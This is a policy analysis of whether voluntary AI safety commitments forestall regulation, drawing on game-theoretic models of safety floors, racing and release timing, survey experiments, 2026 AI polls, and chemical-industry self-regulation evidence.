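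A strict law that keeps products off the market also prevents people from learning about them through use. A disclosure law adds evidence without blocking any products. The reply is therefore a good argument against waiting with no reporting duties in place, but a weak one for passing the strict law first.

Developers can also wait, and this affects whether legislators should. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. If developers held back while legislators gathered evidence, *d* would be close to 0 and the threshold for acting now would be close to 1. Legislators would lose little by waiting, but developers and their customers would lose out from the pause.

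### A regulator that leads or follows

*A Game-Theoretic Framework for AI Governance* (Zhang, Yue and Fang, 2023) describes regulation as a Stackelberg, or leader-follower, game in which either the company or the regulator can lead. The company chooses how to invest, develop and deploy to get the highest return after compliance costs. The regulator chooses standards to minimize losses from the technology's risks.

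Zhang and colleagues would let companies lead in ordinary civil uses, because mistakes such as a shop recommending the wrong product do little damage and regulators can't foresee where the technology is going. In medicine, finance, self-driving cars and the military, they want the regulator to lead, because mistakes may be irreversible and companies don't bear all of the harm. They want the same whenever a system's capabilities pass some threshold, which would presumably cover frontier AI.

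These are recommendations and not results, since Zhang and colleagues don't solve the game for any particular payoffs. They point out that a leader can do better than it would if both sides moved at once, but a legislature might do better still by following. In the earlier example with strict and lax frameworks, the legislature loses 5 if it leads or if both sides move at once, and only 3 if it follows. The case for leading is stronger when the company can go back on its framework, or when harm arrives before the legislature can respond.

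Leading also takes more knowledge. A regulator that follows has to judge what the company has built, while one that leads has to predict how the company would respond to standards that don't exist yet. That response depends on costs and profits the company may prefer to hide. Zhang and colleagues assume that the regulator can predict it. Yet they let companies lead in civil uses partly because regulators can't see far ahead, and that problem is at least as bad at the frontier.

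### Safety floors announced before development

A regulator that moves first can make things worse by requiring too little. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models two companies that build a product one after the other. A base developer trains a general-purpose model, and a downstream firm adapts it to a particular use, such as medical screening. Before they start, a regulator announces minimum safety levels for the base model, the final product or both. The companies then agree on how to split the revenue. The base developer invests in safety, and the downstream firm adds more if it wants to or has to. Either company can walk away, which leaves both with nothing.

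In the simplest version, each unit of safety in the final product brings in revenue of 1, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds. The two companies split the revenue equally, so each earns 0.5 per unit. Each stops adding safety at 0.25, where its marginal cost reaches 0.5. Without regulation, the product has a safety level of 0.5, and each company makes a profit of 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25² = 0.1875.

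If the regulator requires a safety level of 0.4 for the final product and nothing for the base model, safety falls from 0.5 to 0.4, even though the product already exceeded the floor. Before the floor existed, the base developer had a reason to invest, because the downstream firm would have added only 0.25 by itself. Now the downstream firm has to reach 0.4 even if the base developer contributes nothing. It would make 0.5 × 0.4 − 0.4² = 0.04 by doing so, which is still better than walking away. The base developer would receive 0.2 without investing, which is more than the 0.1875 it gets by investing, so it stops investing.

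With equal shares, every floor on the final product between 0.375 and 0.5 backfires in this way. If the floor is below 0.375, the base developer earns more by investing as before. The table applies Laufer and colleagues' formulas to several combinations of floors, again with equal shares.

| Floor on base model | Floor on final product | Final safety | Base developer's payoff | Downstream firm's payoff |
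|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.5 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| None | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.04 |
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.41 | 0 |
| 0.5 | None | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A strict floor on the final product alone also raises safety to 1.0, but the base developer then contributes just enough to keep the downstream firm from pulling out, and takes all the profit. With floors of 0.5 on the base model and 1.0 on the final product, each company adds 0.5 and both earn more than they did without regulation.

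The two firms could have agreed to do this without a law, but the agreement wouldn't hold. Once the base developer has added its 0.5, the downstream firm makes 0.25 if it keeps to the agreement and 0.31 if it adds only 0.25, and the base developer can predict this. A law stops the downstream firm from backing out, and Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies call for regulation.

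Backfiring can also happen when the shares are unequal. Laufer and colleagues prove that for any split in which both companies get something, some weak floor on the downstream firm lowers safety. Their proof assumes that costs rise with the square of the investment. They also find backfiring in simulations where the companies invest in performance as well as safety.

To avoid the trap, a regulator has to know roughly how safe the product would be without a law. That is hard to judge early on, and an unsure legislature may compromise on a modest floor, which is the kind that can backfire. The model also makes the regulator's task easier than it is in practice, because it assumes that everyone can measure safety on a single scale, that passing a law takes no resources, and that every company complies.

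Laufer and colleagues don't consider a law passed after the base developer has invested, but their formulas can be used to calculate its effects. If the base developer has already invested 0.25, expecting no regulation, a floor of 0.4 on the final product changes nothing, because the downstream firm would reach 0.5 anyway. A floor of 1.0 would require the downstream firm to add 0.75, at a cost of 0.56 for revenue of 0.5, so it would abandon the product. The strictest floor it could accept is about 0.93. A surprise law therefore avoids the backfiring, but it can't achieve what two floors announced in advance would have.

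### Sanctions and pledges in a race

Han and colleagues model developers who race for a large prize, such as market dominance. In each round, a developer either takes safety precautions, which cost money and time, or skips them and moves *s* times as fast. If an unsafe developer wins, a disaster may wipe out its winnings. The prize is so large that the cost of precautions and any profits during the race hardly matter.

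If *s* = 1.5, unsafe developers finish 1.5 times as fast as safe ones. Payoffs are per round, and winning the whole prize at the safe speed is worth 1. Two safe developers get 0.5 each. Two unsafe developers get 0.75 each if there is no disaster, or 0.75(1 − *p*) on average, where *p* is the probability of a disaster. An unsafe developer racing a safe one wins the whole prize and gets 1.5(1 − *p*) on average, while the safe one gets nothing.

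As a group, developers do better by being safe when 0.5 > 0.75(1 − *p*), which means that *p* is above about 0.33. What they actually do is another matter. Han and colleagues assume that developers copy whoever is doing well. The strategy that tends to spread is the one that does better against a rival who is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Adding up the two cases, a safe developer gets 0.5 + 0 and an unsafe one gets 1.5(1 − *p*) + 0.75(1 − *p*). Safety wins only if *p* is above about 0.78. (For other speeds, the two boundaries are 1 − 1/*s* and 1 − 1/(3*s*).)

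When *p* is between 0.33 and 0.78, developers race unsafely even though they would all be better off if they were all safe. At *p* = 0.5, for example, two unsafe developers get 0.375 each. They would get 0.5 each if both were safe, but either could then get 0.75 by being unsafe while the other stayed safe.

A sanction that slows down every unsafe developer helps in this band. Below it, the sanction does harm by the model's standard, because speed is worth the risk. At *p* = 0.1, two unsafe developers get 0.675 each, and a sanction that made them play safe would cut this to 0.5. Above the band, the sanction has little effect, because developers are already safe. To punish unsafe behavior only where it is harmful, a regulator would have to know both the risk and the speed advantage. Collingridge's dilemma is that the regulator lacks this knowledge.

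Han and colleagues therefore prefer voluntary pledges with sanctions for breach. Before a race, two developers can agree to be safe, and the pledge takes effect only if both sign. The punishment for a signatory who then cuts corners is a loss of speed. A developer who refuses to sign faces no punishment, but a rival who was willing to sign will now cut corners as well, so refusing no longer gives anyone a safe opponent to beat. The choice is between 0.5 with a pledge and 0.75(1 − *p*) without one, the same comparison as for the group as a whole. Developers have a reason to sign when *p* is above 0.33 and to refuse when it is below, so the regulator doesn't have to estimate *p*.

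In simulations with a population of 100 developers, pledges reduced unsafe racing in the middle band of risk without suppressing it where risks were low. They worked about as well whether the other signatory or an outside institution punished violations. Punishment had to be effective, however, because some developers signed and then cheated when it slowed the punisher as much as the offender.

This result depends heavily on the model's assumption that a disaster harms only the developers. If a disaster also caused harm to the public worth nine times the prize, unsafe racing would be harmful from a risk of about 0.03 instead of 0.33. Developers' own payoffs would not change, so they would still refuse to sign below 0.33. Between 0.03 and 0.33, pledges would fail to prevent a harmful race, and a sanction on everyone would be justified after all. This seriously limits the argument for pledges,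 since most worries about frontier AI concern harm to the public.

Han and colleagues also assume that somebody can enforce a pledge, but nobody can enforce a safety framework that the company may rewrite. A legislature could change this by making it illegal to break a published commitment, and it could act early because it wouldn't need to know how large the risk was. The simulated developers learn by copying success, but frontier developers may not, because there are only a few of them and even one disaster might be unacceptable.

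### Three papers on when to release a model

Three papers from 2026 deal with the release of a finished or nearly finished system. In all three, companies may release too early, but the reasons differ, so the remedies do too.

*Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint, models companies whose AI systems improve the longer they work on them, but who each want to release before their rivals. In this model, all of them release earlier than is best for society. A minimum quality standard can fully correct this. Taxes on unsafe releases correct it only partly, because companies still want to be first. Voluntary commitments can work if rivals can observe and believe them. A compulsory delay between announcement and release makes the problem worse, because companies race to announce and a system's quality is fixed once it is announced. That last result would be relevant to the June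 2026 executive order if its 30 days of government access became compulsory and developers couldn't improve their systems during that time.

Choi and colleagues get a more mixed result by letting companies learn from each other. Two companies each have a product that may be unsafe. Each can release its product immediately, which reveals whether it is safe, or test it privately for one period, which catches an unsafe product only some of the time. A company that releases first keeps more than half of the market if its rival follows later. The two products may have similar flaws because many AI systems derive from the same few models.

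If private tests are perfect, early release teaches nothing that a test wouldn't. Let each product be unsafe with probability 0.52, with a profit of 1 if it is safe and a liability of 1 if it isn't. Releasing early then has an expected loss of 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04 in the first period, so the companies would jointly prefer to wait. With a moderate correlation between the products' risks (0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1) and equal weight on both periods, their choices depend on the early mover's market share:

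- At 70 percent, each company releases early whatever the other does.
- At 60 percent, each releases early only if it expects the other to. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by "fear of missing out".
- At 55 percent, both wait.

If private tests are poor and the products are very similar, each company may prefer to wait for another to release first and reveal whether the technology is safe. Fewer companies then release early than would be best for them as a group, and a law that delayed release would not help. Whether too many or too few companies release early depends on the risk, the quality of the tests, the similarity of the products and the advantage of moving first, so a regulator would need to know something about all four.

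Choi and colleagues propose correcting companies' incentives partly through liability. A company should pay *D*/(1 + *C*), where *D* is the harm to society and *C* is the benefit to consumers for each unit of the company's profit. If consumers gain as much as the company and the harm is 10, the company should pay 5. It pays less than the full harm because it doesn't receive the full benefit. Because liability doesn't remove the advantage of being first, they think direct regulation based on risk assessment may also be necessary.

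Guerreiro and colleagues doubt that liability would work even for a single company, because developers may be more optimistic than everyone else. Suppose a release is worth 5 to users, who pay the developer that much for it. Society expects harm of 8, but the developer expects harm of 2. Even if it has to pay for all the harm, the developer expects a profit of 3, so it releases. A regulator could instead charge a tax in advance, adjusted to the developer's beliefs, but it can't observe those beliefs, and a developer could lower its tax by pretending to be pessimistic.

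Guerreiro and colleagues propose a staged release. When the risk is uncertain enough, the regulator first limits the number of users. It then looks at what happened and either approves a wider release or orders the company to withdraw the product. This achieves the best outcome even if the regulator doesn't know what the developer believes. Companies sometimes limit a release voluntarily, as Anthropic did in April 2026 when it offered its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group, an example the researchers cite. But they find that an unregulated developer will test on too many people, because it ignores most of the harm to others and underestimates the rest.

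| Paper | Why companies release too early | Preferred remedy | What the regulator has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* | They want to be first and ignore harm to others | Minimum quality standard | What quality is best, and how to measure it before release |
| Choi and colleagues | They want to be first and may fear missing out | Liability, with direct regulation if needed | Harms and benefits, the risk, and how companies compete |
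| Guerreiro and colleagues | They ignore harm to others and are too optimistic | Limited release, then approval or withdrawal | Society's own estimate of the risk, and the results of the trial |

The last column probably matters most in practice. To set a minimum standard, a regulator must already know what it could learn from a staged release. But the regulator in Guerreiro and colleagues' model still has to weigh benefits against expected harm and judge how much a trial of a given size would reveal. It also sees the same results as the developer, which a real regulator might not see unless a law required the developer to share them.

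The papers also differ on a simple law that makes every developer wait six months. In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, companies respond by fixing their models' quality sooner. In Choi and colleagues' model, the delay stops a harmful race if private tests are good, but otherwise it may only postpone learning that everyone needs. In Guerreiro and colleagues' model, a delay without users produces no information, because only use reveals the risks.

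Choi and colleagues and Guerreiro and colleagues both assume that a company can stop further harm by withdrawing an unsafe product. That is plausible for a model that runs on the company's own servers, but not for one that other people have already downloaded. Guerreiro and colleagues briefly consider releases that nobody can reverse. A trial then has no value, and the regulator should allow the release if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms and forbid it otherwise. The regulator has to make that decision using its early estimate of the risk, however poor.

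## Experiments and polls on public demand for law

Models of forestalling assume that people want a law less once companies have acted voluntarily. Researchers can test this by describing a voluntary step to people and seeing whether their support for a law changes. Experiments on environmental and similar rules have had mixed results, and no published experiment seems to have tested the effect on AI. Many polls show that most Americans want binding rules on AI, but this doesn't show whether company promises weaken that demand.

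### An experiment on six environmental laws

*Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (Malhotra, Monin and Tomz, 2018) reports experiments on voters, activists and government officials, three groups that demand environmental rules. Its online supplement, *Supporting Information for Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* (2018), describes the samples. The voters were 1,708 US adults. The activists were 2,374 people connected with the Audubon Society, a bird conservation group, and 1,722 people who had signed a petition for action on climate change. The officials, most of them local, were in two samples of 923 and 608 people.

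Each participant read a short argument for a law and one against it, then gave an opinion on the law. One of the six laws was a ban on plastic containers for prepackaged food and drinks. The participant then imagined that companies had taken a voluntary step, and judged the same law again. The step was broad if all companies in the industry took it and narrow if only half did. It was also either deep or shallow. For plastic, a deep step meant containers with at least 70 percent recycled content, and a shallow one meant 30 percent. Finally, the participant judged the law a third time, with the number of companies switched from all to half or from half to all.

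The table shows changes in average support, measured on a scale from 0 to 100. Most cells hold a range because Malhotra and colleagues calculated separate averages for the first, second and third law that each person judged.

| Group | All companies, deep step | All companies, shallow step | Half of companies, deep step | Half of companies, shallow step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audubon affiliates | −20 to −21 | −13 to −16 | −2 to −3 | −1 to −3 |
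| Petition signers | −17 to −19 | −10 to −13 | −1 | 0 to +1 |
| Officials, first sample | −11 to −12 | −7 to −10 | −2 to +1 | −2 to +1 |

How many companies took part mattered far more than how much they promised. Activists' support for the law fell by at most 3 points when half of an industry promised a lot, but by at least 10 when a whole industry promised a little. When all companies took part, activists' support fell 4 to 8 points further if the step was deep rather than shallow. Voters' support also fell more when all companies took part, but Malhotra and colleagues found that voters made no distinction between deep and shallow steps.

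Some of the shallow steps were very modest. One law would have required new cars to get 60 miles per gallon by 2020, and the shallow step was a promise of 40. Existing rules already required an average of 38 or 39 across cars and light trucks.

In Malhotra's (2019) simulations, supporters of regulation won 68 percent of the time when companies did nothing, 4 percent after substantial action by the whole industry, and 16 percent after modest action by the whole industry. He suggests that people may see an industry-wide program as a true substitute for a law, and warns that "industry-wide greenwashing may be effective". If real voters pay more attention to how many companies take part than to how much they do, companies could prevent regulation by offering less than the 4 units of safety they needed in the 10-unit example.

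Nearly every company would have to take part, though. The researchers tested more levels of participation with the second sample of officials. Support for a law fell by 1 to 4 points when 50 or 55 percent of companies took part, by 4 to 6 points at 75 percent, by 8 at 95 percent, and by 13 or 14 when every company did. If AI followed the same pattern, a single holdout could undo much of the effect. If one of the six signatories had refused to join the White House accord, participation among the six would have been 83 percent, which corresponds to a fall of roughly 6 or 7 points.

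In an earlier working paper with the same title, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2017) wrote that the effect appeared only when nearly all companies took part. The published article makes the weaker claim that the effect was strongest when all companies took part.

Asking people the same question several times might have pushed them to change their answers. To check, Malhotra and colleagues ran two further experiments in 2018, with about 2,000 people each, in which some participants never gave an initial opinion. The results were about the same.

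The wording may have widened the gap between the broad and narrow versions, because the broad one stressed that companies were acting "without being required by the government", while the narrow one drew attention to the companies that did nothing. Participants also had to accept the voluntary step as described. In a real dispute, campaigners would say that the promise was too weak or that the companies would break it, and for AI they could point to promises that developers have already withdrawn. The effects in the table are therefore probably larger than those a real announcement would produce.

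### When company action raises support

Dana and Nadler (2019), in *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance*, considered whether company action on a problem would persuade people that a law is unnecessary, because the problem seems under control, or that a law is needed. In two studies, they found that announced changes in company practice can raise support for legislation, although the effect depends on people's political orientation. They suggest that legislators could use corporate endorsements when explaining a bill to the public.

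The results most likely differ because the researchers asked about different laws. Dana and Nadler asked about laws requiring the same practice the companies had adopted. Malhotra and colleagues always asked about laws that went further than the voluntary step, such as a ban on genetically modified food when companies had agreed to label it. A person could decide that labels make a ban unnecessary and still want a law that requires labels.

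Public support for a law may also depend on who acts. The American Bar Foundation's *Public Opinion, Private Governance, and the Influence of Source Credibility* describes a research project on whether McDonald's decision to stop selling eggs from caged hens affects its customers' support for a ban on cages. When one well-known company changes, people learn that the change is affordable, and a law is still needed to make its rivals follow. If a whole industry changes, the law has no company left to act against until one backs out.

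Political orientation could matter because an endorsement from business may carry more weight with people who usually distrust regulation. Some companies may want tougher laws. Dana and Nadler cite research suggesting that a company can adopt costly measures to trigger a tougher law that raises its rivals' costs.

If the strictness of the law explains the difference, the AI companies' promise to hire outside auditors should make a law requiring auditors easier to pass and a law requiring government approval before release harder to pass. Forestalling would then keep legislation close to what the companies had already accepted rather than prevent it. This is still a guess, and to test it researchers would have to vary both the number of companies taking part and the strictness of the law in one experiment.

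### Polls on AI in 2026

*The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules. The survey ran on 10 and 11 June 2026, used opt-in online panels and had a margin of error of 4.2 points. Respondents preferred required government review of the most advanced models to voluntary review by 65 percent to 22, and government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 percent to 24. Majorities of both parties agreed. Support for required review was lower among voters under 35, at 50 percent.

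The sponsor has a position, so the poll's wording matters. *AI Toplines* (AI Policy Institute, 2026), the full questionnaire, defines company-led standards as ones that companies would write and follow, "with the companies themselves evaluating whether they are meeting those standards". No answer matched the view of someone who wanted independent auditors to check industry standards, which is roughly what the White House accord later promised. The question about required review gave no arguments for either side, but two questions earlier, respondents had read about cyberattacks, bioweapons and nuclear attacks, along with critics' worries about slower development.

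The institute also asked about federal oversight in eight different ways, and a majority expressed support each time, ranging from 59 to 78 percent depending on the wording.

Few voters in the poll want to bar state AI laws while there is no federal law to replace them. Only 16 percent said that states should not be allowed to regulate AI. Another 20 percent would let states set their own rules, and 50 percent would let them regulate "until Congress passes federal legislation". The institute adds the last two groups together and concludes that 70 percent want states to keep some authority. But people who chose the 50 percent option might accept a federal law that displaced state rules, even one that barred states from setting stricter rules.

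The polling company Verasight surveyed 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June, with a margin of error of 2.8 points, and sponsored the survey itself, according to its *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026). As a check, the table compares Verasight's questions about companies and government with those of the AI Policy Institute.

| Pollster | Choice | Government or required (%) | Companies or voluntary (%) | Not sure (%) |
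|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Policy Institute | Required or voluntary review before release | 65 | 22 | 14 |
| AI Policy Institute | Government-led or company-led standards | 62 | 24 | 14 |
| Verasight | Final say in disputes over AI safety | 49 | 15 | 35 |
| Verasight | Whom to trust more on whether a model is safe, the government or Anthropic | 30 | 14 | 56 |

Respondents in both surveys favored the government by at least two to one, but Verasight's were much less certain. The question about Anthropic concerned its public dispute with the US government over a new model, and more than half of respondents didn't know enough about the dispute to have an opinion. Verasight's highest figures were for questions whose results show no "not sure" answer. In Verasight's *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026), 89 percent supported making companies disclose safety test results, 89 percent supported independent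 review before deployment, and 81 percent would let the federal government block a model that posed a risk. Some of these supporters might have answered "not sure" if given the option.

Party made little difference here too. In Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026), 53 percent of Democrats and 52 percent of Republicans wanted the government to have the final say.

Verasight also asked people why they thought AI companies propose rules for their own industry. Only 9 percent thought the companies mainly wanted to protect the public, while 43 percent thought they mainly wanted to benefit themselves. Another 15 percent saw both motives equally, and 33 percent weren't sure. This suspicion might make companies' promises less effective at forestalling a law, since people could discount them. But the question was about proposed regulations, not voluntary commitments,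 and the self-interest it described was blocking competition. Respondents had no option to say that companies were trying to avoid a stricter law, which is the motive in the forestalling models.

Two more surveys help show how much results depend on the sponsor and the question. In a survey by Anthropic, which has an interest in the rules, over 70 percent of Americans wanted the government to play a role in regulating AI. Support was strongest for action on privacy and child safety, so people who want regulation do not necessarily want laws on frontier models. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey of 1,320 US adults from a randomly sampled panel. Between 16 June and 19 July, 68 percent said the government had done too little to regulate AI, as did 58 percent of Republicans. In an earlier wave, in February and March, 52 percent wanted the federal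 government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent weren't sure.

Outside the United States, the preference for government varies by country. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a conjoint experiment in which people in seven countries judged hypothetical sets of rules with randomly varied features. On average, they preferred government authority to private authority over AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Brazilians slightly preferred self-regulation by technology companies, and people in India and South Africa had no significant preference. The experiment comes close to testing whether companies' actions forestall public demand for law, but it varied who would make the rules, not what companies had already done.

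### Why polls can't show forestalling

A poll measures how many people want a law now, when companies have already made promises. The forestalling effect is the difference between that number and the number who would want a law if the companies had promised nothing, so a poll alone cannot measure it. If 65 percent want required review today, the companies' frameworks could have lowered support from 80 percent or raised it from 55 percent.

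Repeating a poll doesn't solve the problem. The share of Americans who told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done too little rose from 65 percent in February and March to 68 percent in the summer. The change is within sampling error, even among the 1,241 people who answered both times. Between the two waves, President Trump issued his June order inviting developers to share their models voluntarily, and demand for regulation didn't noticeably fall. But Anthropic had restricted its Mythos model in April because it could find and exploit software vulnerabilities, which might have increased demand and hidden an effect of the order. Many respondents may not have heard of either event. All of these June and July surveys ended before the White House accord, so they can't show how people reacted to it.

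The correlational evidence is also inconclusive. If companies' promises reduce demand for regulation by increasing trust, people who trust companies more should want less regulation. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* found no significant link between trust in technology firms and support for regulating AI. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025), the link depended on whether the analysis controlled for how risky people thought AI was. Neither result shows how a new promise would affect the opinions of people who hear about it.

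If an industry-wide promise moved 12 percent of voters from required to voluntary review, the AI Policy Institute's result would change from 65–22 to 53–34, and required review would still be well ahead. But in the forestalling models, companies only need to make a campaign for a law seem not worth running, which could happen while most people still tell pollsters they want a law.

In another question in the same survey, Verasight described a bill that would transfer half of AI companies' stock to a public fund, and told a random half of respondents that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed it. Support was 64 percent with his name and 69 percent without it, a gap barely large enough to detect in samples of that size. Researchers could similarly tell one random group that all leading developers have agreed to outside audits, tell a second that only half have, and tell a third nothing. They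 would then ask each group whether Congress should require audits and whether it should require approval before release. Participants should also have a chance to write to a legislator or donate to a campaign, because supporting a law in a survey takes little effort and no money.

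## Evidence from chemicals, nuclear power and cars

Surveys record how people react to reading about a promise. In older industries, companies made such promises and researchers could measure what the companies did afterwards, sometimes at thousands of plants over a decade or more. The table gives the order of events in six cases. The EPA is the US Environmental Protection Agency, and CFCs are chlorofluorocarbons, refrigerants that damage the ozone layer.

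| Case | Who moved first | Who wrote the technical content | What made it bind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic releases, from 1987 | Congress, by ordering disclosure | Congress for the reports, each company for its cuts | Law for the reports, nothing for the cuts |
| Responsible Care, 1989 | The chemical industry's trade association | The association | A condition of membership, with outside certification from 2005 |
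| 33/50 Program, 1991 | The EPA, by inviting companies to cut | The EPA for the national goals, each company for its own | Nothing in law |
| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after 1979 | A federal regulator, followed by the industry | The industry's institute | The regulator's power to close a plant |
| Three-point seat belt, 1959 | Volvo | Volvo | A federal law on seat belts nine years later |
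| CFCs, 1987 to 1990 | Governments, by treaty | Governments for the limits, companies for the substitutes | The treaty |

### Toxic releases after a disclosure law

In 1986 Congress passed a law requiring factories to report how much they released of several hundred toxic chemicals. The requirement set no limits on the releases. The EPA published the first figures, for 1987, in June 1989.

Maxwell and colleagues used these figures to test their model of forestalling, which predicts that companies cut pollution more when a law is more likely. They chose 17 chemicals that they describe as unregulated at the time. Releases of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992.

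Maxwell and colleagues could not observe the threat of a law directly, so as a stand-in they counted the members of two conservation groups, the Sierra Club and the Natural Resources Defense Council, per thousand residents of each state. A state with many members has people who care about pollution and an organization that could campaign against it. They then compared membership with the pollution that the main polluting industries released per dollar of goods shipped.

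A simple comparison of membership and releases could mislead, because pollution can also affect membership. People may join a group because a local factory pollutes, or people who care about clean air may move to clean states. Maxwell and colleagues therefore first predicted each state's membership from other facts about it, such as the share of residents with a degree and the Republican share of the 1988 presidential vote. They then checked whether states with higher predicted membership had lower releases.

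Releases were lower in states with more members, but the effect was small. One extra member per thousand residents was associated with releases lower by about 5 percent of the average, and the average state had only 2.2 members per thousand. Releases per dollar of goods fell each year by about 9 percent of the average, regardless of membership. Differences between states in the threat of a law therefore can't explain most of the 40 percent fall. A threat that grew across the whole country might explain it, but there is no country without that threat to compare against.

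The two-stage method works only if education and voting affect pollution through conservation membership alone. That is doubtful, because a state with many graduates may also have cleaner factories or stricter inspectors. Maxwell and colleagues call the result "highly significant", but it only just passes the usual 5 percent test. They also report no correction for using six years of figures from each state, which are not six independent pieces of evidence.

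In a separate calculation, states with more members of conservation groups cut their releases more between 1987 and 1992, even after allowing for how much they had released to begin with.

Companies might have cut releases anyway if doing so saved money. Thomas Lyon, one of Maxwell's co-authors, concluded in an article for the Cato Institute (2003) that savings played only a modest part in voluntary environmental action. He describes a project in which the Natural Resources Defense Council helped a Dow Chemical plant in Michigan cut toxic emissions by 37 percent and save $5.6 million a year. The group then invited 65 other companies to try something similar, and none accepted.

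The disclosure law may have done more than any of this. It gave campaigners information they would otherwise have had to gather themselves. In the 10-unit example, lowering the cost of a campaign from 5 to 4 makes companies offer 2 units instead of nothing. Investors reacted too. Maxwell and colleagues cite one study in which the stock value of reporting companies fell by $4.1 million on the day the figures came out, and another in which the companies with the largest falls later cut their emissions more than their peers. But there are no figures from before 1987, so nobody can measure how much of the decline the law caused.

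The best-known evidence for forestalling comes from a case in which a legislature had already acted. Congress left emissions cuts to the companies but made them publish their figures. Anyone could compare these figures, because a pound of a given chemical is the same quantity at every plant. AI developers' safety tests have no such common unit, so a law requiring developers to publish their results might put much less pressure on the worst of them.

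### Paying volunteers with fewer inspections

In February 1991 the EPA asked companies to cut their releases of 17 chemicals. EPA's *The 33/50 Program* lists the national goals as cuts of 33 percent by 1992 and 50 percent by 1995, from 1988 levels. Companies set their own targets, and Resources' *A Voluntary Approach to Environmental Regulation* notes that they were free to go back on them.

Maxwell and colleagues report that releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 42 percent between 1991 and 1994, compared with 22 percent for the other chemicals in the EPA's inventory. They suggest that the program signaled a greater threat of federal regulation. But the EPA had picked these chemicals, and their releases may have been easier to cut than those of the others.

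The program also took credit for reductions made by companies outside it or before it began. According to *Toxic Substances*, an assessment by Congress's auditor, the GAO, outside companies made 26 percent of the reductions, and 40 percent came before the program existed. Participants' cuts after it began therefore make up between 34 and 60 percent of the total, depending on how much those two groups overlap, and participants might have made some of those cuts anyway.

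*Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law* (Innes and Sam, 2008) found that the program reduced pollution. Regulators scrutinized participants less, and companies joined partly because they expected this. Companies were also more likely to join if they operated in states with many environmentalists. The EPA had said that it would not relax its oversight of participants, so either its inspectors acted differently or companies received less scrutiny without any formal decision.

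The 33/50 program was voluntary, but it depended partly on the EPA's enforcement powers. The EPA could reward participating companies with fewer inspections because it already enforced other laws against them. CAISI does not inspect developers under threat of a fine, so it cannot offer them fewer inspections in return for cooperation.

In his Cato Institute article, Lyon argues that American agencies usually create voluntary programs when political resistance has made a law impossible, not when a law is coming. The Clinton administration, for example, turned to voluntary energy programs after it abandoned a proposed energy tax in 1993. Lyon thinks the prospect of a program can even do harm, because an industry that expects help from one after defeating a bill will fight the bill harder and do less on its own beforehand.

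### Did Responsible Care members do better?

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Public opinion turned against chemical companies, including those that had nothing to do with the leak. In October 1989 the main US trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

The program had six codes containing more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to carry out certain activities but did not set the results they had to achieve. For example, a company had to have a waste-reduction program but could decide how much waste to cut. King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, point out that it could comply by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described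 the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members but had not expelled any for poor performance, and antitrust rules limited how far it could punish them in other ways.

King and Lenox compared members with non-members at 3,606 facilities between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business. Companies that joined tended to be larger and better known, and dirtier than others in the same business. After 1990 the industry as a whole cut emissions faster than before, but members did not speed up. In the main analysis, members improved more slowly than non-members.

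When King and Lenox controlled for permanent differences between companies, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This second method estimates the effect of membership only from companies that joined or left during the period, and few did. The result supports the conclusion that membership didn't help, but it can't establish that membership made companies worse.

A fair comparison has to account for why companies joined. The program would look less effective than it was if it attracted companies that wanted advice because they found pollution hard to cut, and more effective if it attracted companies that were about to clean up anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using factors that affected whether a company joined but shouldn't have affected pollution at the plant under study. In an example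 from an earlier version of the paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, political pressure on a Dow plant in New Jersey might make Dow more likely to join but wouldn't directly change emissions at a Dow plant in Louisiana.

With this correction, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 percent compared with similar plants outside the program. Pollution across all 3,278 plants was falling by about 4 percent a year, so the increase offset roughly four years of that decline. The exact figure is somewhat uncertain. Most estimates in the earlier version showed no effect, and a few showed an increase of 7 to 9 percent in air pollution relative to plant size. The correction would also fail if Dow responded to pressure in New Jersey by moving polluting work to Louisiana. Still, neither version found that the program reduced pollution on average.

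King and Lenox suggest that a code might make things worse because outsiders judge companies by membership. A poor performer can then join, gain some protection from critics and relax its efforts. In the forestalling models, the public at least receives the safety that companies offer, whereas members of a code could gain protection without providing that safety.

The evidence on accidents, by contrast, favors members. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, 2013) estimates that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year for every 100 plants, a reduction of 69 percent. A method that matches members with similar non-members gives a much smaller reduction of 0.66 accidents, or about 15 percent if the starting rate is the same.

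The most likely reason for the contrast is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and injures its workers, while routine emissions mostly harm other people. If AI developers behave similarly, their voluntary rules should be better at preventing the theft of a valuable model than at preventing harm customers do with it.

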